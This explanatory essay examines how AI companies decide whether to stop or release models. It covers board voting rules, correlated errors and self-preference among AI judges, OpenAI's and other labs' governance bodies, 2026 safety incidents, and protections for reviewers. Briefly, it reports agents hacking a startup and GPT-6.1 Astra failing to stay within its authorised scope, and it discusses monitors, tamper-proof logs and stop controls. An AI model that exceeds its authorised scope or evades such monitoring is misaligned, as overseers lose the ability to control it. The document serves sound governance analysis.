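The calculations so far assume that reviewers vote according to what they saw. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) asked whether a rational juror would do this when a conviction requires unanimity. One juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. The others would then presumably have seen signs of guilt, so a juror who leans towards innocence has reason to doubt herself and vote guilty. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen says this creates "perverse incentives" that can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals more common than under majority rule.

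A board that must be unanimous to approve a system has the same problem as a jury that must be unanimous to convict. Suppose again that 20% of systems are unsafe. A reviewer who notices an apparent defect should think there is a 64% chance that the system is unsafe. But her objection matters only if the other two reviewers have found nothing, and in that case the chance falls to 16%. If she thinks approving an unsafe system is as bad as rejecting a safe one, she should approve.

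The reviewers cannot all suppress their objections every time, because their approvals would then carry no information and no reviewer would have a reason to defer to the others. Their behaviour is stable when each suppresses about 61% of her objections. A unanimity rule would then approve 38% of unsafe systems and block 11% of safe ones, both worse than under a majority rule.

This result assumes that a false approval and a false block are equally bad. If the reviewer thinks a false approval is ten times as bad, she should object whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. At 16%, she should report what she saw. But with a fourth reviewer, the chance falls to about 6% when the other three have found nothing, so she again has a reason to stay silent. Under a unanimity rule, reviewers on a larger board can therefore be less honest than those on a small one.

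Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Each person received a clue that was right 70% of the time, then voted for the equivalent of conviction or acquittal. Under unanimity, the theory predicts that people whose clue suggests innocence will vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. Participants did so a little over a third of the time in the smaller groups and just under half the time in the larger ones.

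People did vote against their own evidence, but in groups of six they did it less often than the theory predicted. At the predicted rate, a group of six that needed a unanimous vote to convict would convict about 19% of innocent defendants. If people voted against their evidence 48% of the time, the group would convict only about 7%, because a single holdout can prevent a conviction. Honest voters who needed only four votes out of six would also convict about 7%. In the experiment, groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory.

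Discussion may reduce the problem further. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication or the possibility of a mistrial to the theory and shows when jurors do best by voting honestly. When they do so in these models, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. Reviewers who can discuss defects with each other don't have to guess what their colleagues' votes mean. But rival teams that all want a launch may not share everything they know, so the board cannot rely on discussion alone.

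*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* found that people behaved significantly differently when they voted in turn than when they voted together, although in theory strategic jurors should behave in much the same way. A sensible precaution is for reviewers to write down their findings before hearing anyone else's, then discuss them and vote at the same time. This also makes the first speaker's mistakes less likely to spread.

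### "Someone else will catch it"

Reviewers may also look less carefully because they know others are looking. The political scientist Scott Sagan described this danger in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article about proposals to put more guards at US nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. He argued that extra guards could make a site less secure because they may all fail for the same reason, each may leave the work to the others (which he called social shirking), and managers who feel protected may take more risks.

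Social shirking could cancel the benefit of extra signatures on a safety approval. If each of the three reviewers grew careless and noticed only a third of defects instead of 70%, all three would miss a defect about 30% of the time, so their signatures would protect against false approvals no better than one careful reviewer's.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, used a computer simulation to test the effect of adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about failures with a common cause. A simulation can show that an effect is possible, but not how often real guards shirk. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that Sagan's arguments show that site managers need to think carefully about the number of guards, but do not rule out a substantial benefit from adding more.

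One way to discourage shirking is to make a single named person accountable for the decision. The US weapons laboratories' yearly letters work roughly this way. Each director writes a separate letter, so no director can assume that a co-signatory has read the difficult parts.

The drawback of a single signatory is that anyone who wants an approval has only one person to persuade. If she ignores her advisers, the decision has the same error rates as one reviewer's. If she doesn't understand all three components, her signature shows only that she trusted the people who do.

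The three-team company can combine the two approaches. Each reviewer would sign a specific claim, such as "the monitor receives every file read", and describe how she checked it. The chair would sign the decision to proceed and answer each outstanding objection in writing. If the agent later failed, the company could see whether a reviewer had missed a defect or the chair had dismissed a warning. Two reviewers should still check each of the most important claims separately, so that one can catch the other's mistakes.

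### AI reviewers from the same developer

The company could also ask AI models to review the agent. They could read every record of its work, which no human board has time to do. But suppose the company uses 20 copies of Team A's model and all 20 approve. If training has taught the agent to treat a dangerous action as ordinary maintenance, the copies have probably learned the same thing.

Models from different companies can still make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families on language questions. Together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. Their majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been with independent errors, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

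Correlated errors limit how much a panel gains from adding judges. Under a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. When *r* is 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.5.

More capable models may make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they shared characteristics or were more accurate. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they had no publicly known connection. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as capability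 rose.

A benchmark on Colombian law suggests that several models are more useful for raising claims to check than for voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer. The benchmark gave no way to tell which model that was, but a safety board can often check. If one of 15 AI reviewers claims that the agent can read confidential files without leaving a record, an engineer can test the claim.

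Most of this evidence comes from questions with fixed answers. Models might make more varied mistakes in an open-ended software review, and the company can check whether they do before relying on them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that is easy to adapt. It takes the cases where at least one of two models is wrong and calculates the share where both make the same mistake.

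Suppose the company plants 100 defects in test systems, and each of two AI reviewers misses 30. If both miss the same 24, the second reviewer catches only 6 of the 30 defects that the first one missed. In total, 36 defects get past at least one reviewer, so the measure is 24 out of 36, or 67%. It would be about 18% if the reviewers' errors were independent.

AI reviewers may also favour models related to them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranked models' answers to medical questions. Every judge favoured its own model, on average placing that model's answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and answer quality did not explain the difference. *CAREBench* (2026) is closer to a safety review because its judges decided whether answers about child safety were unacceptable. Across 7,489 decisions, judges were modestly less likely to reject answers from their own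 model family.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most judges gave related models too much credit even when they had a list of specific requirements to check. The effect was strongest for GPT-5 on a coding test, but two Llama models gave related models too little credit on a health test.

Other researchers have found much weaker effects. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a judge's own model and described the effect in earlier work as real but small, varied and mostly due to writing style. In one of the studies it reviews, eight of 20 judges favoured themselves and nine did the opposite. Another found that strong judges mostly preferred their own answers on checkable tasks because those answers were right. The company therefore cannot assume that its AI reviewer is unbiased, or biased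 by any particular amount.

*CoEval* (2026) prevents judges from favouring related models by dropping any judge made by the same company as the model under test. For the three-team agent, this would exclude every model the developer has built from judging. Models from different companies could still make the same mistakes.

The board should treat an AI reviewer from its own company much like an employee under pressure, and give its objections more weight than its approval.

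### Matching the rule to the stage

Every voting rule rests on an assumption about how harmful delay is. A company that requires unanimity assumes it can tolerate holding back many safe systems, while one that lets a single person approve assumes that waiting for others would do more harm than the mistakes they might catch. These harms change as a system moves from training to release.

| Decision | Suitable rule | Assumption about delay |
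|---|---|---|
| Continue training in isolation | One named approver who has heard the teams, with any reviewer able to order a short pause | A day's pause is cheap, but weeks of idle compute are not |
| Begin internal use | Board decision after hearing every team, with a written answer to each objection | Staff can wait a few weeks while the board investigates |
| Make a minor update | One named approver, if the integrated tests pass | Frequent delays would cost more than the few defects a full board would catch |
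| Release a system the company can withdraw | Board decision after a hearing, with unanimity on the most severe risks | Lost sales matter, but less than a serious accident |
| Publish a model for anyone to download | Unanimity after a hearing | Even a long delay costs less than a mistake nobody can undo |
| Stop a running system | Any one authorised person | A needless stop wastes only a few hours |

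A single approver is suitable for training only while isolation works, and OpenAI's incidents in 2026 showed that isolation can fail. If the agent gains new access during training, the company should apply the voting rule for internal use.

Minor updates need less scrutiny because fewer of them are dangerous. If only 1% are unsafe, requiring unanimity is better than requiring a majority only when approving an unsafe update does more than about 127 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Some defects in an AI agent could do that much harm, so the single approver should handle only updates that do not affect an interface assumption.

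Delay can also be dangerous, because the agent may keep running with its old monitor if the board blocks a better one. Unanimity works badly here because one mistaken objection can keep the weaker monitor in place. The board should compare the proposed monitor with the one already in use, and consider restricting the agent until the new one is ready.

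## Who can stop a model inside today's AI companies

Even if the three-team board adopts a sensible voting rule and votes to block the agent, the company could still put it into use the next day. Whether it does depends on what the company has agreed to do with the board's vote.

A board can have four kinds of power. It can advise an executive, who then decides. It can have the power to approve, so that the agent must wait until the board says yes. It can have a veto, so that the agent goes ahead on schedule unless the board stops it first. Or it can have the power to reverse a decision that someone else has already made.

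A board that only advises can stop far fewer unsafe systems than one whose approval is required, even when its members judge well. The careful hearing described earlier let through 7.6% of unsafe systems. Suppose an executive overrules one in five of the board's refusals and is no better than the board at telling which refusals are mistaken. The company would then approve about 26% of unsafe systems (7.6% plus a fifth of the other 92.4%), close to the 30% that a single reviewer would approve.

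Approval and veto powers also differ when a board lacks time to review every system. Suppose 100 systems are due for a decision, 20 of them are unsafe, and the board can examine only 60. If the other 40 are typical, 8 of them are unsafe. All 40 wait under an approval rule, which frustrates the teams that built the 32 safe ones, but go ahead under a veto. Reversing a decision later helps only if someone can undo the harm. That may be possible when a company withdraws a chatbot, but not when an agent has leaked source code.

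### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews two reports. A Capabilities Report gives the results of tests for dangerous abilities. A Safeguards Report lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests or, if it finds the safeguards too weak, suggest stronger ones or different conditions of use.

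These are all recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership" (the chief executive or their designee) makes the decision. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a launch by withholding its opinion.

The group does make the final decision on two earlier matters. It approves the threat models, which describe how a dangerous ability could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case. The second power could matter a great deal in the three-team company. If Team A called a retrained model a routine update, the board might never hear about it unless someone had the authority to disagree.

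Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes final decisions when the group needs them. The chair can therefore decide the group's recommendation alone, and the executive who receives it is the one who appointed the chair. Leadership could let a difficult member's term end instead of dismissing them.

The group also tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This is reasonable, because a reviewer who demands a month's delay when a small change to the permissions would do wastes everyone's time, and colleagues may stop listening. But it also means that reviewers consider the disruption their advice would cause before leadership has weighed it. In the three-team company, a board that suspected a serious flaw but could not yet locate it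 might hesitate to recommend stopping, because that is about the most disruptive and least targeted advice it could give. It would be safer for the board to report the danger in full and leave the executive to argue for a less disruptive remedy.

The group also considers the risk that other developers' models already pose. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would have to conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. The public acknowledgement is a useful check, but OpenAI would benefit from the change and also judges whether it meets the conditions.

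### A framework under revision

These rules come from the framework's second version, dated April 2025. In a separate May 2026 document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting the framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* explains that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. In late September the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten version by mid-November.

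OpenAI's wording in November suggests that the advisory group's role may be getting weaker. *Managing frontier AI risk* says that determinations "may be reviewed with" the group, whereas under the 2025 framework every covered model's Capabilities Report goes to the group before deployment. "May" makes the review sound optional, and "with" doesn't necessarily mean that the group does the reviewing. But the evidence is only four words in a public summary, and the new framework could keep the old procedure.

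The group also depends on other employees to run the tests and compile the reports. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the Financial Times was right, the group could have kept all its formal powers while losing some of the people who supplied its evidence.

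In December 2025, OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners who would work closely with its teams (Coulton 2025, *OpenAI*). The council might notice a flaw that employees had missed, but it would have no power to stop a model.

### The committee above the chief executive

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls OpenAI Group, the company that builds the models. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which is the most obvious candidate to overrule the chief executive on safety.

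OpenAI set up its safety committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Three directors and Sam Altman, the chief executive, led it. Four months later it became an independent oversight committee without Altman. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) names its members as Zico Kolter, the chair and a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed.

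Kolter was still the chair in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. OpenAI's *Our structure* still listed D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman among the Foundation's directors in mid-2026, though that list does not show who sits on the committee.

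Accounts of the committee's power differ somewhat. Under the Preparedness Framework, it can review leadership's decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision "where necessary", so a launch goes ahead if the directors do nothing. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by campaigners who followed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, describes stronger powers, with the Foundation holding approval rights over safety and security decisions and able to halt a model's release. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, wrote that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra.

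The accounts are compatible if "final say" means that nobody inside the company can overrule the committee once it objects, but not if it means that every release must wait for the committee's consent. The difference is large for a busy committee of outside directors, because if they only have the power to object, they have to notice a problem in time.

| Body at OpenAI | Power over a launch | Who chooses its members | If it does nothing |
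|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Advice | Company leadership | Leadership can decide anyway |
| Chief executive or a delegate | Approval | The chief executive chooses the delegate | The launch waits |
| Safety and Security Committee | Oversight, and authority to delay a release | The Foundation's board | Under the framework, leadership's decision stands |
| Foundation board | Reversal | Not stated in the framework | Leadership's decision stands |

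The Foundation is in a strong position on paper. It appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so neither helps run the business whose models the committee oversees.

The Foundation board's power to reverse a launch decision has two weaknesses. Altman, who makes or delegates that decision, is himself a board member. The Foundation also owns a significant share of OpenAI Group, so a long delay could reduce the money available for the Foundation's charitable work, even if its directors own no shares themselves.

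Another difficulty is whether the committee gets the information it needs. Company leadership briefs it on safety tests for major releases, and it has regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams, which gives a worried engineer another way to reach it. At Boeing, approved experts knew about a dangerous test result that never reached the regulator, so it matters whether committee members can question engineers without a manager present.

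Christiano has at least shown he is willing to disagree in public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, though he warned that these figures were only rough statements of belief. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which is a fair standard for his own committee. According to Сизов, Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's safety incidents by the time Christiano joined.

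### Other companies' signatories

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which graded twelve companies' policies, lists risk governance as one of four parts of a good policy, alongside identifying, analysing and treating risks. Companies tend to write more about dangerous abilities than about who signs off on a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds thresholds for such abilities in nine policies, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but someone still has to make any decision that a threshold triggers.

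Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has since been replaced, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final decision on whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether those safeguards were adequate. Before proceeding, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors.

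This gave the board and the trust a chance to object in time, but the policy did not require their consent before launch. In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He would understand the models as well as anyone, but the engineering standards described earlier would not count someone directly responsible for the work as independent.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 called for "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. It gave three examples, including the company's AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. This gives the bodies more power than OpenAI's group, which advises. However, because the framework names several possible bodies, managers could choose the one most likely to agree. The three-team company could avoid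 this by naming one board for each stage.

Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework left the judgement to senior decision-makers, after input from internal and external researchers, but did not specify which executives they were. That year, xAI planned to appoint "risk owners", each responsible for an area such as cyber attacks or loss of control. Giving each risk an owner may help prevent the careless sharing of responsibility discussed earlier, but it does not show outsiders whether one owner can stop a launch that the others want.

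METR also notes that xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most other companies. Using a fixed score makes the decision less vulnerable to pressure on a reviewer, such as a threat to their bonus. But people choose the benchmark and the passing mark, and they can change both. A score that measured only Team A's model would also be little help to the three-team board.

### Rules for several teams' components

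None of these policies has a rule specifically for components from rival teams. OpenAI's framework comes fairly close to covering the agent as a whole, because it applies to agentic systems, including important ones that only employees use.

The framework lists the claims that could support an argument that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm, including claims about the model's alignment, oversight of its actions and limits on its access. These three match the work of Teams A, B and C. OpenAI requires a company-wide group to examine a deployment's safeguards together, and in November it wrote of judging the "combined protections".

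Some of the suggested tests also involve more than one team. To check a monitor, testers might train a hostile agent or pretend to be one, and see how often the monitor catches it. The framework also suggests recording the agent's actions in a database that nobody can edit. Team B would have to rely on Team C for this log, and the test would show whether it was complete.

But the framework allows one or more of these claims to cover each path to harm. Team A could argue that alignment alone is enough, and if the group agreed, nobody would have to show that the monitor worked with the model. The framework also does not assign anyone to keep track of the assumptions that one team makes about another. In 2024, OpenAI promised to build an "integrated safety and security framework" because safety involved many teams, and it reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to work more closely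 together. Teams that work closely may share more information but find it harder to tell each other to stop.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document on legal duties, also commits the company to updating its safety report for a model covered by EU law if the model's integration into OpenAI's systems materially increases the risk. That could apply to Team C's decision to give the agent a new tool. But someone would first have to recognise that the risk had increased, and Team C might not be the best judge of that.

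### A test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a body much closer to a joint sign-off board. When Microsoft was putting OpenAI's models into its own products, the two companies set up a Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. OpenAI understood the model, while Microsoft understood the search engine around it and the people who would use it.

*OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (Kevin Roose, The New York Times, June 2024) reports that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said some employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval before the test, and that the board learned of it from reports of Bing's strange behaviour and did nothing to stop a wider release.

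Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. It later confirmed that small trials had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The company said the safety board had not reviewed these trials beforehand but had approved them later.

The two accounts still differ on how serious this was. Kokotajlo saw a company ignoring a safety procedure and a board that accepted it. Microsoft says the trials were small and the board was eventually satisfied. But even on Microsoft's account, the board was supposed to approve models in advance and approved this one afterwards. By then it would have been harder to refuse, because refusing would have meant admitting that the public had already used an unapproved model.

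OpenAI's directors were also slow to hear about the test. In *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025), Keach Hagey reported that an independent director learned of it from an employee in a hallway. According to Hagey, Altman had told the directors that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4, but when Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

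Microsoft and OpenAI were separate companies with a contract, so Microsoft could run a trial on its own computers without OpenAI's help. Teams A, B and C share an employer that could make such a trial much harder. The permission software could block any version of the agent that lacked a valid approval, and the board could publish its decisions to all staff so that nobody would have to ask a colleague whether an approval existed. Team C should not control the software check alone, because it also wants the launch.

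### Who decided in 2026

OpenAI stopped or restricted its own models several times in 2026, which gives some evidence of how its structure works under pressure.

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber capabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused internal work on the model until that work met stricter security controls. By then it had restricted other work after the Hugging Face incident. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then assessed each job before letting it resume.

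OpenAI's pause on training runs worked like an approval rule, since the runs could not resume until someone found them acceptable. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that people could not continue their work until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

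OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the secured environments first. That order is sensible, but it shows how a pause can affect rival teams differently. In the three-team company, Team B might be back at work within days while Team A's training waited for weeks. Whoever chose the order would influence the competition between them, and each team would have a reason to describe its work as safety research. The board could reduce arguments over this by agreeing on the order before any pause begins.

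The published accounts do not identify who ordered these measures. Glaese and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained them to the press, but that does not show whether either of them made the decision or what the advisory group recommended. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate would make the decision.

OpenAI was clearer about who must act when a monitor raises an alarm. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Likely breaches of critical security boundaries go to safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff who are unsure what happened therefore do not have to prove that the model is dangerous before pausing the activity.

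Staff apparently did not always manage this. In the incident of 20 September, the exercise continued for about two and a half hours after a person began to investigate. If the August rule covered the exercise, OpenAI missed its deadline by roughly two hours. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to "track and stop AI workloads". It can stop a research job's further outputs within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports, and researchers do not have to build a stop mechanism into each project. This is an improvement, because the authority to stop a model is of little use if the system takes an hour to respond. But Control Room would have saved very little time in September if most of the delay came from deciding whether to stop.

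Astra reached customers in early September. Axios (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. If Сизов is right about the Safety and Security Committee's power, its members at least allowed the release, but OpenAI has not said whether they voted on it or whether they set the restrictions.

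Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, wrote that the company had dropped plans to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI also described holding the model back in November. Again, neither account names the person or body that made the decision.

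The GPT-6.1 Astra case is probably the best evidence that safety concerns can stop a product inside OpenAI. The August and September pauses followed embarrassing incidents, when continuing as normal would have been hard to defend. Astra failed a test that the company ran itself, before any customer could complain. But outsiders hear about a refusal when the company or a newspaper reports it, and they do not hear how often leadership rejected advice to stop. Three refusals would be stronger evidence if the advisory group had objected three times than if it had objected thirty times.

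### An unpublished standard

A more awkward problem with the Astra decision is that the 2025 framework does not contain the standard OpenAI would have to meet. Under the framework, if a model reaches the Critical level for cyber capabilities, OpenAI should "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

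By mid-August, some of Astra's training and evaluations had met what OpenAI called its new standards, while a significant number remained paused. The company could argue that it had followed the rule, since it stopped work, set a higher standard and resumed only the work that met it. Critics can answer that nobody outside the company could check this. OpenAI had written the standard, decided when its own work met it and released the model before publishing the rewritten framework.

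OpenAI's position has some merit. Its engineers were learning how to contain a new kind of model, and waiting for a polished policy would have left them with the old, weaker controls. The company published a good deal about its monitoring and isolation in August. In late September it released guidelines for safer training, said they would change, and asked for comments. Those guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, so they could not show whether Astra had been ready for customers three weeks earlier.

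Security is a reasonable excuse for withholding some details of the controls, because a full description might help an attacker or a model get around them. It is a weaker excuse for not disclosing who approved the standard, which claims they required evidence for, and whether the advisory group agreed. The three-team board could write its standard before it sees the agent's results and give a dated copy to someone outside the company, so that there would at least be a record of any later change.

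### Legal duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its procedures, and how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law also bars retaliation against employees who assess critical safety risks and gives them an anonymous way to report concerns.

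SB 53 does not say who should decide whether to stop a model. If a company writes that its chief executive decides after hearing advice, it follows its own description as long as the chief executive does that. The law does more to make a company's rules enforceable than to make them strict. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which would hurt a small firm but is little compared with the revenue a leading developer might lose from a delay.

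The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to separate four responsibilities:

- Oversight of serious risks belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- Executives own the risks that arise from their work and manage them.
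- At least one other executive supports and monitors this work, and must not also run research or product development.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit provides assurance that the system works.

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and compute, and set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. In the three-team company, the executive in charge of the agent could own its risks but could not be the only person monitoring how well the company managed them. But the code does not require the company to let any of the four veto a launch.

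OpenAI responds to both sets of rules in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo, responsible for complying with the California law and another, OpenAI Ireland, for complying with the European code. OpenAI Ireland's directors oversee serious risks for EU purposes. If a model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level, the company will not deploy it without further safeguards. When it considers the risk acceptable, it will record why and what foreseeable changes could undermine that conclusion.

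This identifies the company for a regulator to contact, but not the person who can block a model. For detail on who governs deployment, OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of its Preparedness Framework that gives the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate. The directors of OpenAI Ireland may have real authority over what it offers in Europe, but it is less clear that they could stop the parent company from training a model in the United States or giving it to American staff. Those decisions are made long before a model is ready for European customers.

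OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the governance framework. The advisory group, the heads of safety and preparedness, and several other executives can propose them. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and OpenAI Ireland's directors for oversight, and the company promises to publish them with reasons within 30 days. An executive who weakened a reviewer's role through this document would therefore have to leave a public record. But the change could be in force for up to a month before anyone outside the company read about it, and a model could be launched in that time.

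## Ways to protect reviewers who remain employees

If the directors of the three-team company give the review board the power to block the agent, an executive who wants it launched could still replace the board's chair, cut its testing budget or give its members poor ratings at bonus time. Insulating the board means taking these powers away from people who gain from a launch. Every rule that does this has a drawback, and most protect against only one kind of pressure.

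### Appointment and dismissal

An executive who chooses the reviewers can pick people who rarely object, without asking them to do anything improper. The company can prevent this by having its directors appoint the reviewers. The directors would have to look for candidates themselves, since approving a list from the chief executive would change very little. The search takes their time, and directors who know little about AI may mistake a confident engineer for a careful one.

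A single five-year term protects reviewers once they have the job, because they don't have to please anyone to be reappointed. Staggered terms also protect the board as a whole. If one of five seats falls vacant each year, an executive who gained control of appointments would need three years to choose a majority, compared with one year at most if all five seats came up every year. However, the company may have to keep a reviewer whose knowledge is out of date, which in AI can happen in much less than five years.

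A reviewer's term offers little security if an executive can end it early. The company needs a rule that only the directors can dismiss a reviewer, and only for a cause such as misconduct or neglect. The rule should state that an unpopular refusal is not a cause. It should also cover closing the review board, which would remove every reviewer without the company having to justify any dismissal. In the early 1960s NASA had an Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance, funded by the human spaceflight programme. It had disappeared from the organisation charts by 1963, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

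### Budget and pay

A manager who cannot dismiss reviewers may still be able to withhold their funding. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had failed to fix this problem for decades. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA create separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programmes they oversaw. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office. NASA created one at headquarters but did not give its head direct authority, and safety work across the agency still depended on other programmes for funds. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, but programmes were still "buying" analysis from safety staff when Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven.

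An AI review board's budget has to include compute as well as money. If the board needs Team A's permission to run the agent on thousands of test tasks, Team A can always say it has no compute to spare. The directors could instead reserve a fixed amount of compute for the board for two years at a time. Some of it would sit idle between reviews, but Team A could borrow it as long as the board could take it back at once.

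Removing launch bonuses would not fully protect reviewers, because managers could still retaliate through ordinary raises. At Boeing, managers could still retaliate through salaries after the company reformed its system. The three-team company could give each reviewer the median raise for engineers of the same grade. This would leave managers no discretion to abuse, but the company could not reward excellent reviewers. Paying for each defect found would be worse, because reviewers would look for many trivial defects instead of one serious one.

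### Evidence and a route to the directors

Reviewers need the right to order new tests as well as to read existing documents. During Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's wing. Engineers assessing the damage wanted pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but the programme's leaders thought these were unnecessary and so did not authorise them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the leaders had dismissed the strike as a maintenance problem long before any analysis began. Access to all of NASA's files would not have helped the engineers, because the pictures they needed had not been taken.

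The main security risk of wider access is that each additional person who can see a model's code or internal workings might leak them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* distinguishes structural information, such as organisation charts, from procedural, operational and technical information. It suggests giving people access in tiers and letting them examine the most sensitive material in a controlled "clean room". The three-team board would need access to technical information, but it could read Team C's logs in such a room without taking copies away.

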